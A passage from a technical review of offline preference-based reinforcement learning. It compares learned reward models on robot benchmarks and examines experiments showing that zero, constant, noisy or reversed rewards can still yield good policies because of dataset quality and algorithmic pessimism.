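| Dataset | Markovian, Kim and colleagues | Markovian, Hejna and Sadigh | Transformer, Kim and colleagues | Transformer, Rajaram and colleagues |
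|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 74.5 ± 21.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 57.8 ± 23.7 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 89.6 ± 28.3 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 74.4 ± 8.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.3 ± 3.9 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 109.7 ± 1.1 |
| Average | 62.4 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 87.1 |

On the two Hopper datasets, scores for the same model with the same labels differed by 10 and 21 points between laboratories, and scores for the Markovian model differed by 59 and 45. On the two Walker2d datasets, scores varied little between laboratories or models. The ranking of reward models on locomotion therefore depends on Hopper, where it is least reproducible. Rajaram and colleagues left out AntMaze, where the transformer had its clearest lead, because developers of another method had reported a "critical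 bug".

The paper's own method, SARA, rewards each step by how closely the trajectory so far resembles a learned summary of all the preferred segments. SARA was designed for labels with many mistakes, so the paper tested it by reversing 10%, 20% or 40% of the human choices; reversing 50% would leave the labels with no information. On Walker2d medium-expert, the transformer scored 109.7 with the original labels, 109.4 with 20% reversed and 93.7 with 40% reversed. With 40% reversed, SARA scored 109.0, and a third method, which trains the policy without a reward model, scored 108.6. Other datasets were more sensitive to reversed labels. On Hopper medium-expert, the transformer's score fell steadily from 89.6 to 53.1.

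Rajaram and colleagues interpret stable scores as robustness to labeling mistakes, and report a statistically significant advantage for SARA over the transformer, with 16 wins in 24 comparisons. The comparisons cover six datasets at four error rates each, so they are not independent. With the original labels, each method won on three datasets. Scores could also be stable because the dataset produces about 109 whatever the reward, in which case damaging the labels would not lower them. Training a policy on a constant reward would have distinguished the two explanations, but their main comparisons don't include this test.

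Over the full datasets, the transition-by-transition correlation between the transformer's learned rewards and the true reward was 0.04 on Hopper medium-replay, −0.09 on Hopper medium-expert and 0.50 on Walker2d medium-expert with the original labels. With 20% of the labels reversed, the correlation on Walker2d medium-expert dropped to 0.11, but the policy's score hardly changed.

On Hopper medium-expert, the transformer's policy scored higher than one trained on the true reward, 89.6 against 80.8, but the standard deviations are 28 and 45 points, so chance alone could explain the difference. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that a reward learned from good labels on expert-heavy data can be easier to learn from than the benchmark's own. This is possible, and a low correlation alone doesn't prove that a reward is bad, because two rewards can differ from moment to moment and still favour the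 same behaviour.

### Comparisons published in 2026

Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE on six D4RL locomotion datasets, two AntMaze datasets and five Meta-World tasks. The locomotion and AntMaze labels came from 100 crowdsourced annotators. They compared PrefMoE with three other reward models: a Markovian network, PrefMMT, and an offline version of RIME, which is designed to filter out mistaken labels. They again trained the policies with IQL, using five seeds.

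| Domain | Markovian | RIME | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Meta-World (success, %) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

PrefMoE's lead over PrefMMT is convincing on only some datasets. It is 7 to 9 points (more than three standard errors) on the three medium-replay datasets, but 1 to 6 points (less than two standard errors) on the three medium-expert datasets. Yuan and colleagues say that PrefMMT narrowly wins on the medium maze and explain why, but their table shows PrefMoE ahead there, 65.1 to 60.4.

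They also report that PrefMoE beat the true reward on Walker2d medium-expert, and suggest that preference models can capture aspects of good behaviour that the benchmark's reward leaves out. PrefMoE scored 108.4, while Kim and colleagues measured 107.8 for the true reward and Rajaram and colleagues measured 107.6. The advantage is less than a point, on a dataset where nearly every method scores about the same.

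When Yuan and colleagues reversed a further 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its locomotion score and PrefMMT kept 74%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the score of a policy trained on a useless reward, which the study doesn't include. If such a policy scored 70, PrefMoE's lead over it would have fallen from about 14 points to about 4, and most of what the labels contributed would have been lost. If it scored 10, PrefMoE would have kept most of its lead.

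*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses mainly different datasets to avoid the "survival instinct issue" in D4RL, the finding by Li and colleagues that pessimistic algorithms can do well there with wrong rewards. Its main test has 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. The recordings come from agents that explored unfamiliar states without pursuing any task. For most tasks, a scripted teacher labelled 2,000 pairs.

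The FB-PbRL method first learns from the unlabelled recordings which states each action leads to in the long run. It also learns a policy that takes a task vector as input, a list of numbers that specifies what to aim for. It then uses the labels to determine this vector and fine-tune the rest. The table gives average returns over five seeds, on a scale where most tasks have a maximum of about 1,000.

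| Robot | Best earlier preference method | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313.4 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 846.9 |
| PointMass | 337.5 | 570.8 |

Most of these gaps are far larger than the variation between seeds. On Walker's walk task, for example, FB-PbRL scored 961.5 (standard deviation 4.2), and the best earlier method scored 219.6 (3.7). But much of the gain comes from the first stage. When Yang and colleagues kept that stage but used an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, Walker's average was still 600.6.

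The five earlier methods use the labels in very different ways but performed almost identically on Walker, with averages between 232.5 and 253.8. The labels may not have affected their performance, or the recordings may have been too poor for their policy algorithms. Yang and colleagues did not train these methods on a zero or constant reward, so their results don't show whether either explanation is right.

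For FB-PbRL, the choice of tasks partly makes up for the lack of a control without labels. It learned to make Cheetah walk forwards (920.3) and backwards (983.3) from the same recordings. A policy that ignored the labels would behave the same way in both tests, so it could not do well in both. Yang and colleagues also set the preference loss weight to zero on two tasks, and every positive weight they tried did better. The zero-weight test is close to a control without labels, but their two descriptions of the algorithm differ on whether the labels still adjust the task vector when the weight is zero.

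The differences were much smaller on three manipulation datasets with human labels. FB-PbRL scored 70.2 on one pen-turning dataset and 89.0 on another, compared with 76.3 and 75.1 for a competing method. Its success rate at pressing a button was 71.2%, compared with 70.0% for the best competitor. The standard deviations were between 8 and 14 points, so only the difference on the second pen dataset seems real.

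Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, did include a zero reward. Among these six studies, theirs is the only one that reports such a policy beside its main results:

| Study | Datasets for policy learning | Seeds | Zero or constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | D4RL, Robosuite | 8 | No |
| Hejna and Sadigh | D4RL, Robosuite, Meta-World | 5 | No |
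| Rajaram and colleagues | D4RL | 8 | No, but up to 40% of labels reversed |
| Yuan and colleagues | D4RL, Meta-World | 5 | No, but up to 30% more labels reversed |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepMind Control, D4RL pen tasks, Meta-World | 5 | No, but preference loss switched off on two tasks |
| Zhou and Biyik | D4RL | 5 | Yes, zero reward on every dataset |

Zhou and Biyik mainly wanted to learn a reward from very few labels. Their method chooses which pairs to ask about based on how uncertain the reward model is. They compared it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 D4RL datasets, with 60 scripted labels for each. The reward models differed in how well they predicted preferences on new pairs, but the policies trained on them with IQL all reached similar scores when averaged over the datasets. These scores were equal to or slightly below those from the true reward. They note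 that the reward has little effect on offline reinforcement learning when the data is purely expert.

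## Experiments that replace the reward with zeros, constants, noise or its negative

Most comparisons of reward models omit a simple control, which is to replace every reward with a useless value, retrain the policy on the same data, and measure how far the score falls. Shin and colleagues ran this control in 2021 with zeros and constants. Li and colleagues ran a much larger version in 2023 that also used noise and the negative of the true reward. They learned of the earlier work only after submitting their paper.

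### Earlier hints

One warning came from imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains on that reward in a simulator. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of tiny diagnostic tasks, each designed to expose a single flaw. Two of the tasks have only three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two until the episode times out after ten steps, or enter the third and end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep the episode going in the first task and end it early in the second. An algorithm whose inferred rewards are positive everywhere will get a perfect score in the first task without having learned anything about it.

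Freire and colleagues saw this behaviour in real implementations. They tested three versions of generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards a learner for behaviour that a network can't tell apart from the expert's. Two versions matched the expert when each step earned +1 and did worse than random when each step earned −1. The third did the opposite. They also tested a preference-based method, which reached expert level in some runs and random level in others. It compared segments of equal length, which all had the same true return, so the labels contained no information and the reward network kept its random initial values.

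Shin and colleagues cite this paper for the broader claim that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough on standard benchmarks. The paper's experiments don't test that claim, but they show how a constant reward can succeed in a three-state example with agents that learn online.

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied how to train on a small dataset with rewards and a large one without them. They gave every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, the lowest reward in the task, even where that was wrong, and trained CQL on both datasets together. The obvious alternative is to label the large dataset with a reward model fitted to the small one. Their most detailed test used D4RL's Hopper data, with 10,000 labelled transitions, about a million unlabelled ones and ten seeds, and its scores are normalized.

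| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Both, zeros for the unlabelled data | Both, true reward throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

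In the last row, 99% of the transitions had a reward of zero, and the only real rewards came from a policy that acted at random. The result was still within 7 points of the score with true rewards. In the second row, the extra data lowered the score by as much with true rewards as with zeros, so the zeros were not the cause. When medium data was labelled and random data was not, the zeros brought the score 29 points below the one with true rewards, and ignoring the unlabelled data would have been better. Yu and colleagues recovered most of this loss, reaching 33.2, by keeping only the unlabelled transitions to which CQL assigned high values.

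On AntMaze, the same method scored 82.7 on a medium maze, compared with 83.1 with true rewards and 17.2 without the unlabelled data. On a large maze, the three scores were 33.1, 50.2 and 0.7. A reward model fitted to the labelled transitions scored 0.0 on both. However, AntMaze gives a reward of zero everywhere except at the goal, so most of the zero labels were correct. In all these experiments, the labelled part of the data kept its true rewards.

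### Zeros and constants on 17 D4RL tasks

Shin and colleagues trained AWR on 17 D4RL tasks using either the true reward, zero for every transition, or a constant equal to the dataset's average reward, with three seeds for each. The table shows the resulting unnormalized true returns.

| Task | Constant | Zero | "Random" | True reward | Degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, ring road, random | −42.9 | −44.3 | −166.2 | −42.5 | 0.3 |
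| Traffic, highway merge, random | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 160.3 | 57.7 |
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 104.4 | 87.3 |
| Maze2D, medium | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 134.6 | 86.3 |
| HalfCheetah random | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 3934.7 | 3830.2 | −285.8 | 4138.2 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 4096.0 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 401.7 | 560.5 | −285.8 | 669.9 | 11.4 |
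| HalfCheetah expert | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 467.8 | 0.0 |
| Hopper random | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 123.3 | 0.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 1045.6 | 0.0 |
| Hopper medium | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 1152.1 | 0.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 615.8 | 587.3 | 18.3 | 623.0 | 1.2 |
| Hopper expert | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 571.7 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen complete | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
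| Kitchen mixed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.7 |
| Kitchen partial | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The last column measures how much of the performance depends on the true reward. Let T be the return with the true reward, B the best of the three alternatives and W the worst of them. Then

degradation = 100 × max(T − B, 0) / (T − W).

Degradation is the drop in score from the original reward to the best alternative, divided by the drop to the worst alternative. On HalfCheetah medium, the original reward gives a score of 4096.0, the best alternative (the constant) gives 3984.4, and the worst gives −285.8. The degradation is therefore 111.6 / 4381.8, or 2.5%. In the U-shaped maze, the corresponding scores are 104.4, 56.5 and 49.5, so the degradation is 47.9 / 54.9, or 87%.

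Shin and colleagues concluded that many D4RL tasks are unsuitable for judging learned rewards, and chose five for their main experiments: the two mazes, the highway merge, HalfCheetah random and Kitchen complete. They attributed the large losses in performance to recordings that contain random behavior or cover many tasks. In the maze data, for example, only a reward can indicate which of many destinations matters.

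### Constant and learned rewards on the same scale

They also trained policies on rewards learned by OPRL for 16 of these tasks and reported the results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is AWR with the true reward. Their paper doesn't give scores on that scale for the constant and zero rewards, but they can be calculated from the returns above. On HalfCheetah medium, for example, the policy trained on the constant reward scores (3984.4 + 285.8) / (4096.0 + 285.8), or 97. The learned rewards in this table come from OPRL with its usual disagreement-based choice of pairs.

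| Task | Constant | Zero | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 13 | 10 | 93.5 |
| Maze2D, medium | −16 | −11 | 86.4 |
| Traffic, highway merge, random | −73 | −73 | 89.0 |
| HalfCheetah random | 80 | 80 | 113.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 95 | 93 | 100.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 97 | 95 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 72 | 89 | 91.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 106 | 103 | 176.4 |
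| Hopper random | 106 | 10 | 86.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 108 | 91 | 98.4 |
| Hopper medium | 104 | 83 | 93.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 99 | 94 | 81.4 |
| Hopper expert | 108 | 74 | 93.2 |

On HalfCheetah medium, a policy trained on the learned reward scores 103, but one trained on a constant reward scores 97. The learned reward's score of 93.5 in the U-shaped maze is much better evidence that it captured the task, because the constant reward scores only 13 there. On all five Hopper datasets, the constant reward beat the learned reward.

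Zero rewards scored lower than the constant reward on every Hopper dataset, by 96 points on the random data. Unlike zeros, a positive constant gives an episode a higher return the longer the robot stays up. Comparing the learned rewards only with zeros would therefore have made them look better than they were.

### Problems with the test

Shin and colleagues don't explain the "random" column. It looks like the return of a policy that acts at random, not of one trained on random rewards. The value is −285.8 for all five HalfCheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five Hopper datasets, and it stays the same in their tables for three other algorithms. Returns from policies trained on noise would differ between datasets and algorithms. So the study tested only two wrong rewards, both constants. A random policy is a sensible zero point for a scale, but under the formula it can also count as the best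 alternative, as it does in the medium maze and the highway merge, where it beat both constants.

AWR also did badly on expert data with the true reward. Its return on Hopper expert was 571.7, while the policy behind D4RL's reference score gets 3,234.3. On HalfCheetah, it did far worse with expert data (467.8) than with medium data (4,096.0). AWR failed equally with every reward in these rows, so they don't support Shin and colleagues' claim that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data. Their appendix has better evidence from BEAR, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. On HalfCheetah expert, BEAR got 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the constant and 10,628 with zeros.

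Two of the five chosen tasks are doubtful. One is HalfCheetah random, where the degradation is 59.3 / 296.8, or 19.98%, but the rule required more than 20%. The 2021 version of the paper divided instead by the size of T, which was only 11, and got 539%. AWR barely moved the robot on this dataset, whichever reward it was trained with. CQL scored 3,141 on the same dataset with the true reward and −159 with zeros, so the dataset itself is not the problem.

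The other doubtful task is Kitchen complete. Its degradation is listed as 25%, but the returns with the true reward and with zeros both round to 0.3. Rounding could hide a difference of that size, but it can't explain the figure for Kitchen mixed. The return there was 0.5 with the constant reward and 0.3 with the true reward, so the formula gives a degradation of 0%, not the listed 16.7%.

Results for other algorithms also show that the need for the true reward depends on more than the dataset. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, AWR lost less than 5% of its return without the true reward, while CQL's return fell from 5,603 to 1,145 with the constant and to −512 with zeros. In the medium maze, AWR, CQL and BCQ all needed the true reward, but BEAR did slightly worse with it than with either the constant or zeros.

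### Adding noise and reversed rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, using five algorithms: ATAC, IQL, CQL, Decision Transformer and PSPI. PSPI is closely related to ATAC and trains the policy against the lowest value estimate consistent with the data. The wrong rewards were zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the negative of the true reward. Each result is an average over ten seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

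The normalized scores for ATAC show the range of outcomes:

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
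| Walker2d random | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah random | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
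| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper medium, all three wrong rewards beat the true one by 7 to 9 points and beat imitation by almost 40. The standard errors are at most 1.5 points, so these differences are not due to chance. The policies trained on wrong rewards were not faster than the one trained on the true reward. At each step, Hopper's true reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The policy trained on the true reward earned about 3.4 per step and fell after 808 steps on average. The policy trained on zeros earned only about 3.0 per step, but it scored higher because it lasted the full 1,000 steps.

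Hopper random is a more extreme case, where the reversed reward produced a score of 30.5, over five times the score with the true reward. This score corresponds to a return of about 970 in episodes that lasted 959 steps on average, or about one point per step, which a robot earns by standing still. The policy had not learned to hop, but it had learned not to fall, even though the robot in the recordings falls after 22 steps on average.

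On expert data, ATAC lost at most about 3 points with any wrong reward, in line with Zhou and Biyik's remark about such data.

Rewards mattered much more on the more varied medium-replay data. On Hopper medium-replay, replacing the true reward lowered ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points, though its policies still scored well above behaviour cloning. PSPI dropped from 101.4 with the true reward to 31.0 with the negative one. That lower score again corresponds to about one unit of reward per step for 1,000 steps, so this robot was also standing still. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can make offline learning worse when no good reward is available, because it gives a policy more ways to stay within the recorded behaviour.

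The clearest failure was on HalfCheetah medium-expert, half of which is expert data. With the replacement rewards, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 to between 41.0 and 46.4, well below behaviour cloning's 67.9. The medium data scores about 41, so these policies performed like the weaker half of their data. The HalfCheetah robot never falls over, so without a useful reward nothing directed ATAC to the better half. CQL, by contrast, scored 81.2 with zero rewards and 75.2 with the true reward, though it fell to 42.4 with the negated reward.

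### Differences between algorithms

For the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. They also trained policies on the true reward with the same transitions deleted, so the effect of the wrong reward can be separated from the effect of the deletion. The next table shows scores averaged over the ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, where behaviour cloning averages 54.8.

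| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 80.2 | 80.7 | 75.4 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| PSPI | 82.1 | 81.6 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 71.2 | not tested | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| IQL | 71.1 | 33.3 | 48.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| CQL | 73.5 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 40.1 |

ATAC and PSPI did equally well with and without the falls, so the wrong rewards caused their losses, which average between 5 and 15 points. Both algorithms still scored higher than behaviour cloning.

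On Walker2d medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward, 2.0 with zeros and 1.2 with noise, and a larger network did no better. Li and colleagues say that CQL with wrong rewards fails almost completely on all the Walker2d datasets, although it scored 108 with every reward on the expert one. The runs with wrong rewards also had the falls deleted, which is enough to explain the failure on Walker2d medium, because CQL scored only 2.1 there with the true reward and the falls deleted. The experiment therefore doesn't show what wrong rewards would do to CQL if the falls were kept. The same applies to IQL, which on average did worse with the true reward and no falls than with any of the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that value estimates become less stable when no episode ends in a fall.

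HalfCheetah gives a cleaner test of IQL and CQL because its episodes never end early. IQL averaged 60.8 on the five HalfCheetah datasets with the true reward, 45.3 with zeros and 36.4 with the negative reward. CQL averaged 60.7, 50.7 and 41.2 with the same three rewards. Behaviour cloning averaged 48.2.

Decision Transformer was the least sensitive to changes in the reward. It doesn't maximize reward, so a wrong reward has less influence on what it learns. On Walker2d medium-expert, its four scores were between 108.4 and 108.5. The exception was Hopper medium-replay, where its score fell from 84.0 with the true reward to 60.7 with zeros.

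The tuning procedure favours the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tuned the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, trying up to four combinations and keeping the one with the highest true score in the simulator. This choice relied on information about the true reward that an engineer with only the recordings would not have. The scores therefore show what an algorithm can reach with a wrong reward and well-chosen settings, which may be higher than what it would reach with default settings. Tuning doesn't fully explain the results, because they didn't tune Decision Transformer at all. The tuning was also unreliable, because it used only two seeds on D4RL. The settings they chose for PSPI on Hopper medium-expert with random rewards averaged 101.1 during tuning and 58.8 in the final runs.

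These results also provide a rough version of the control missing from Kim and colleagues' comparison of reward models. On the four locomotion datasets in that comparison, Li and colleagues' experiments give an average of 47.8 for IQL with zero rewards and 50.7 for behaviour cloning. Kim and colleagues reported averages of 62.4 for the Markovian model and 83.7 for Preference Transformer, so the human labels probably did contribute something. Most of the contribution must come from the medium-replay datasets, where behaviour cloning scores 26.7 and 19.3. On Walker2d medium-expert, IQL scored 106.2 with zero rewards, only a few points below its score with any of the learned rewards. A score near 109 on that dataset is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of a reward model, although such a score is not quite guaranteed, since ATAC fell to 72.7 there with the reversed reward.

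### Robot-arm tasks and safety tests

For each Meta-World task, Li and colleagues recorded 110 trajectories from a script that solves it, adding random noise to the actions in 100 of them. They then tested the policies on goals that were not in the recordings. They also changed the tasks so that an episode ends when the robot succeeds. In the original version, every episode lasts 500 steps, and they say that such data would generally not favour good policies in the same way. Success rates in percent, averaged over the 15 tasks, were as follows:

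| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| PSPI | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| IQL | 69 | 70 | 56 |
| Decision Transformer | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| CQL | 48 | 43 | 42 |

Behaviour cloning averaged 71%. Even the best algorithms therefore did almost no better than imitation when given the true reward, which limits how much a wrong reward could lower their success rates. On individual tasks, changing the reward made large differences in both directions. ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zeros at inserting an object by hand, but rose from 20% to 50% at closing a box. At inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negative one, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning.

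The reversed reward is a demanding test on these tasks because an algorithm that maximized the reversed return would learn to fail. Li and colleagues scaled the true reward to lie between −1 and 0, so the reversed reward lies between 0 and 1, and a robot that fails for 500 steps collects more of it than one that succeeds quickly. IQL came closest to learning to fail, with a success rate of 11% at inserting the peg.

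Li and colleagues also tested whether the same algorithms avoid danger when the training data contain no examples of it. They took 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a collection of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost, but kept the true reward. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each task did so on 7. ATAC did badly on the tasks that involve driving in circles, where it incurred up to six times the permitted cost. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and each is based on three seeds.

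### Estimating how much a dataset helps

Li and colleagues use the term positive data bias for a property of a dataset: policies that stay within its coverage also do well on the true reward. They estimate it from the wrong-reward scores. If J* is an estimate of the best possible return, then

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negative), 0).

The three values in the inner bracket are the true returns of policies trained on the three wrong rewards. The estimate is close to 1 if the worst of these policies has a true return of zero, and it grows as that policy's return approaches the best possible return.

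For example, with 100 as the best possible normalized score, the estimate is 100 divided by the difference between 100 and ATAC's lowest score with a wrong reward. On Hopper medium, the lowest score is 91.5, so the estimate is 100 / 8.5, or 11.8. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the lowest score is 41.0, so the estimate is 100 / 59, or 1.7. On Hopper expert, even the lowest score is above 100, so the difference counts as zero and the estimate is infinite.

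The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. With CQL's lowest score on Hopper medium, 36.9, it is only 1.6. A low estimate doesn't mean that the reward matters. On HalfCheetah medium, Decision Transformer scores 43.0 with the true reward and with all three wrong ones, which gives an estimate of 1.8. That test could not have distinguished a good learned reward from a bad one, because even the true reward made no difference. Researchers who want datasets that can make this distinction also need the score with the true reward. For ATAC, the gap between that score and the lowest score with a wrong reward is 50 points on HalfCheetah medium-expert and less than half a point on Hopper expert.

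## Why a wrong reward can still produce a good policy

A policy trained with every reward set to zero can do well for two reasons. Some algorithms reduce to plain imitation when the reward carries no information, and imitation is enough when the recorded behaviour is good. Others do better than imitation because their pessimism keeps the policy within the recorded behaviour for whole episodes, and on some datasets almost any policy that stays there also does the task well.

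### Zero reward turns weighted imitation into cloning

AWR, the algorithm Shin and colleagues used for most of their results, fits the policy to the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(A/T). The advantage A is the return that followed the action minus the estimated value of the state, and the temperature T is a positive constant. When T is 1, an action with an advantage of 2 has a weight of 7.4, and one with an advantage of -2 has a weight of 0.14.

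If every reward is zero, the value estimates settle at zero, and so do the advantages. Since exp(0) = 1, all actions have the same weight, and the algorithm becomes behaviour cloning.

The argument for IQL, the usual choice in preference learning, needs one more step because IQL learns from estimated values instead of recorded returns. With zero rewards, its target for Q(s, a) is just γV(s′). Its V(s) is an average of the Q-values of recorded actions, weighted toward the higher ones, so it can't lie outside their range. Let M be the largest absolute value of V in any state. No Q-value can exceed γM in absolute value, so neither can any V, which means M ≤ γM. With γ at 0.99, this is possible only if M is zero. All values and advantages are then zero, so all weights are equal and IQL also becomes behaviour cloning.

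A constant reward has the same effect if episodes never end. A reward of 1 per step makes every state and action worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the advantages are again zero. Random rewards between 0 and 1 amount to a constant of 0.5 plus noise unrelated to the action. A network that averages over many similar transitions cancels most of the noise, while one that memorises single transitions favours some actions by chance. The negative of the true reward, by contrast, produces real advantages, which shift the imitation towards the worst recorded actions.

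Real networks only approximate this result. If training leaves an error of 0.05 in an advantage, and IQL multiplies advantages by 3 before exponentiating, the weight is 1.16 instead of 1. Li and colleagues' scores mostly agree with the derivation: IQL with zero rewards came within 4 points of behaviour cloning on 11 of 15 locomotion datasets. The largest exception was Hopper expert, where IQL scored 66.7 and cloning scored 110.6. The derivation doesn't predict that gap. A plausible cause is the deleted falls, which made IQL unreliable even with the true reward.

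When AWR and IQL score well with zero rewards, the score mainly reflects the quality of the recordings, as Shin and colleagues suspected. Cloning can't explain ATAC's results, because ATAC beat cloning by almost 40 points on Hopper medium with each of three wrong rewards.

### A key, some lava and 500 recordings

Li and colleagues illustrate the second mechanism with a navigation task on a five-by-five grid. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. It starts in the top-right corner and has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step. The agent stays at the key once it gets there and receives no further reward.

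The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the same optimal route to the key. The other 400 all follow a single route into the lava, where the recording stops. Behaviour cloning chooses the most common action in each state, so it also goes into the lava. Its return is −1.19, the total reward from one lava step and 19 ordinary steps.

The comparison algorithm, PEVI, works backwards from the last step. To value a recorded action, it adds the reward to the value of the next state and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the action becomes more common in the data. An action never recorded at that point gets a fixed value, which Li and colleagues set below the lowest return possible under the reward in use. The policy then takes the action with the highest value.

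Suppose all rewards are zero and the penalty for rare actions is switched off, which this deterministic world allows. The floor is −1. No recording contains an action taken after touching the lava, so PEVI values the lava state at −1, along with every action on the recorded route towards it. The recordings that reach the key continue to step 20, so PEVI values their route at 0. It therefore takes the route to the key, even though four fifths of the recordings go the other way and the rewards don't favour it.

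Reversing the reward is a harder test of the floor, because the lava step now earns +1 and reaching the key earns −1. The floor is −2, so the lava route is worth 1 − 2 = −1, plus 0.01 for each step before the lava. The key route is worth −0.92, which is still slightly better if fewer than eight steps come before the lava. PEVI reached the key with the true reward and with all three wrong ones, and each time its return under the true reward was 0.92, the best possible.

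This result depends on the floor. If the floor were 0 in the zero-reward case, PEVI would value both routes at 0 and could not choose between them. Li and colleagues changed the original algorithm to make the floor adjustable, and they built the dataset so that only optimal recordings are full-length. The example therefore shows how the mechanism works, but not how often real data have this property.

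### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues use "survival instinct" to mean a pessimistic algorithm's tendency to choose policies that stay within the recorded data over the long term. Choosing a recorded action at every step isn't enough to stay there. The cloned policy in the grid world chooses recorded actions until it touches the lava, where the recordings stop.

To make this exact, let c(s, a) be 1 if a state-action pair never occurs in the data and 0 if it does. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, although nobody programmed the constraint into it:

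maximise the expected return under the dataset's reward, subject to the expected total of c being zero.

The proof uses a property called admissibility, which concerns all the reward functions that match the dataset's rewards on recorded state-action pairs and take any values between −R and 1 on the rest. An algorithm is R-admissible if, under every one of these functions, its policy does almost as well as any policy that the data cover. One of these functions gives −R to every unrecorded pair, so a policy that often visits such pairs does very badly under it. An R-admissible algorithm must still do almost as well under this function as a policy that visits only recorded pairs, so its own policy can rarely visit unrecorded ones.

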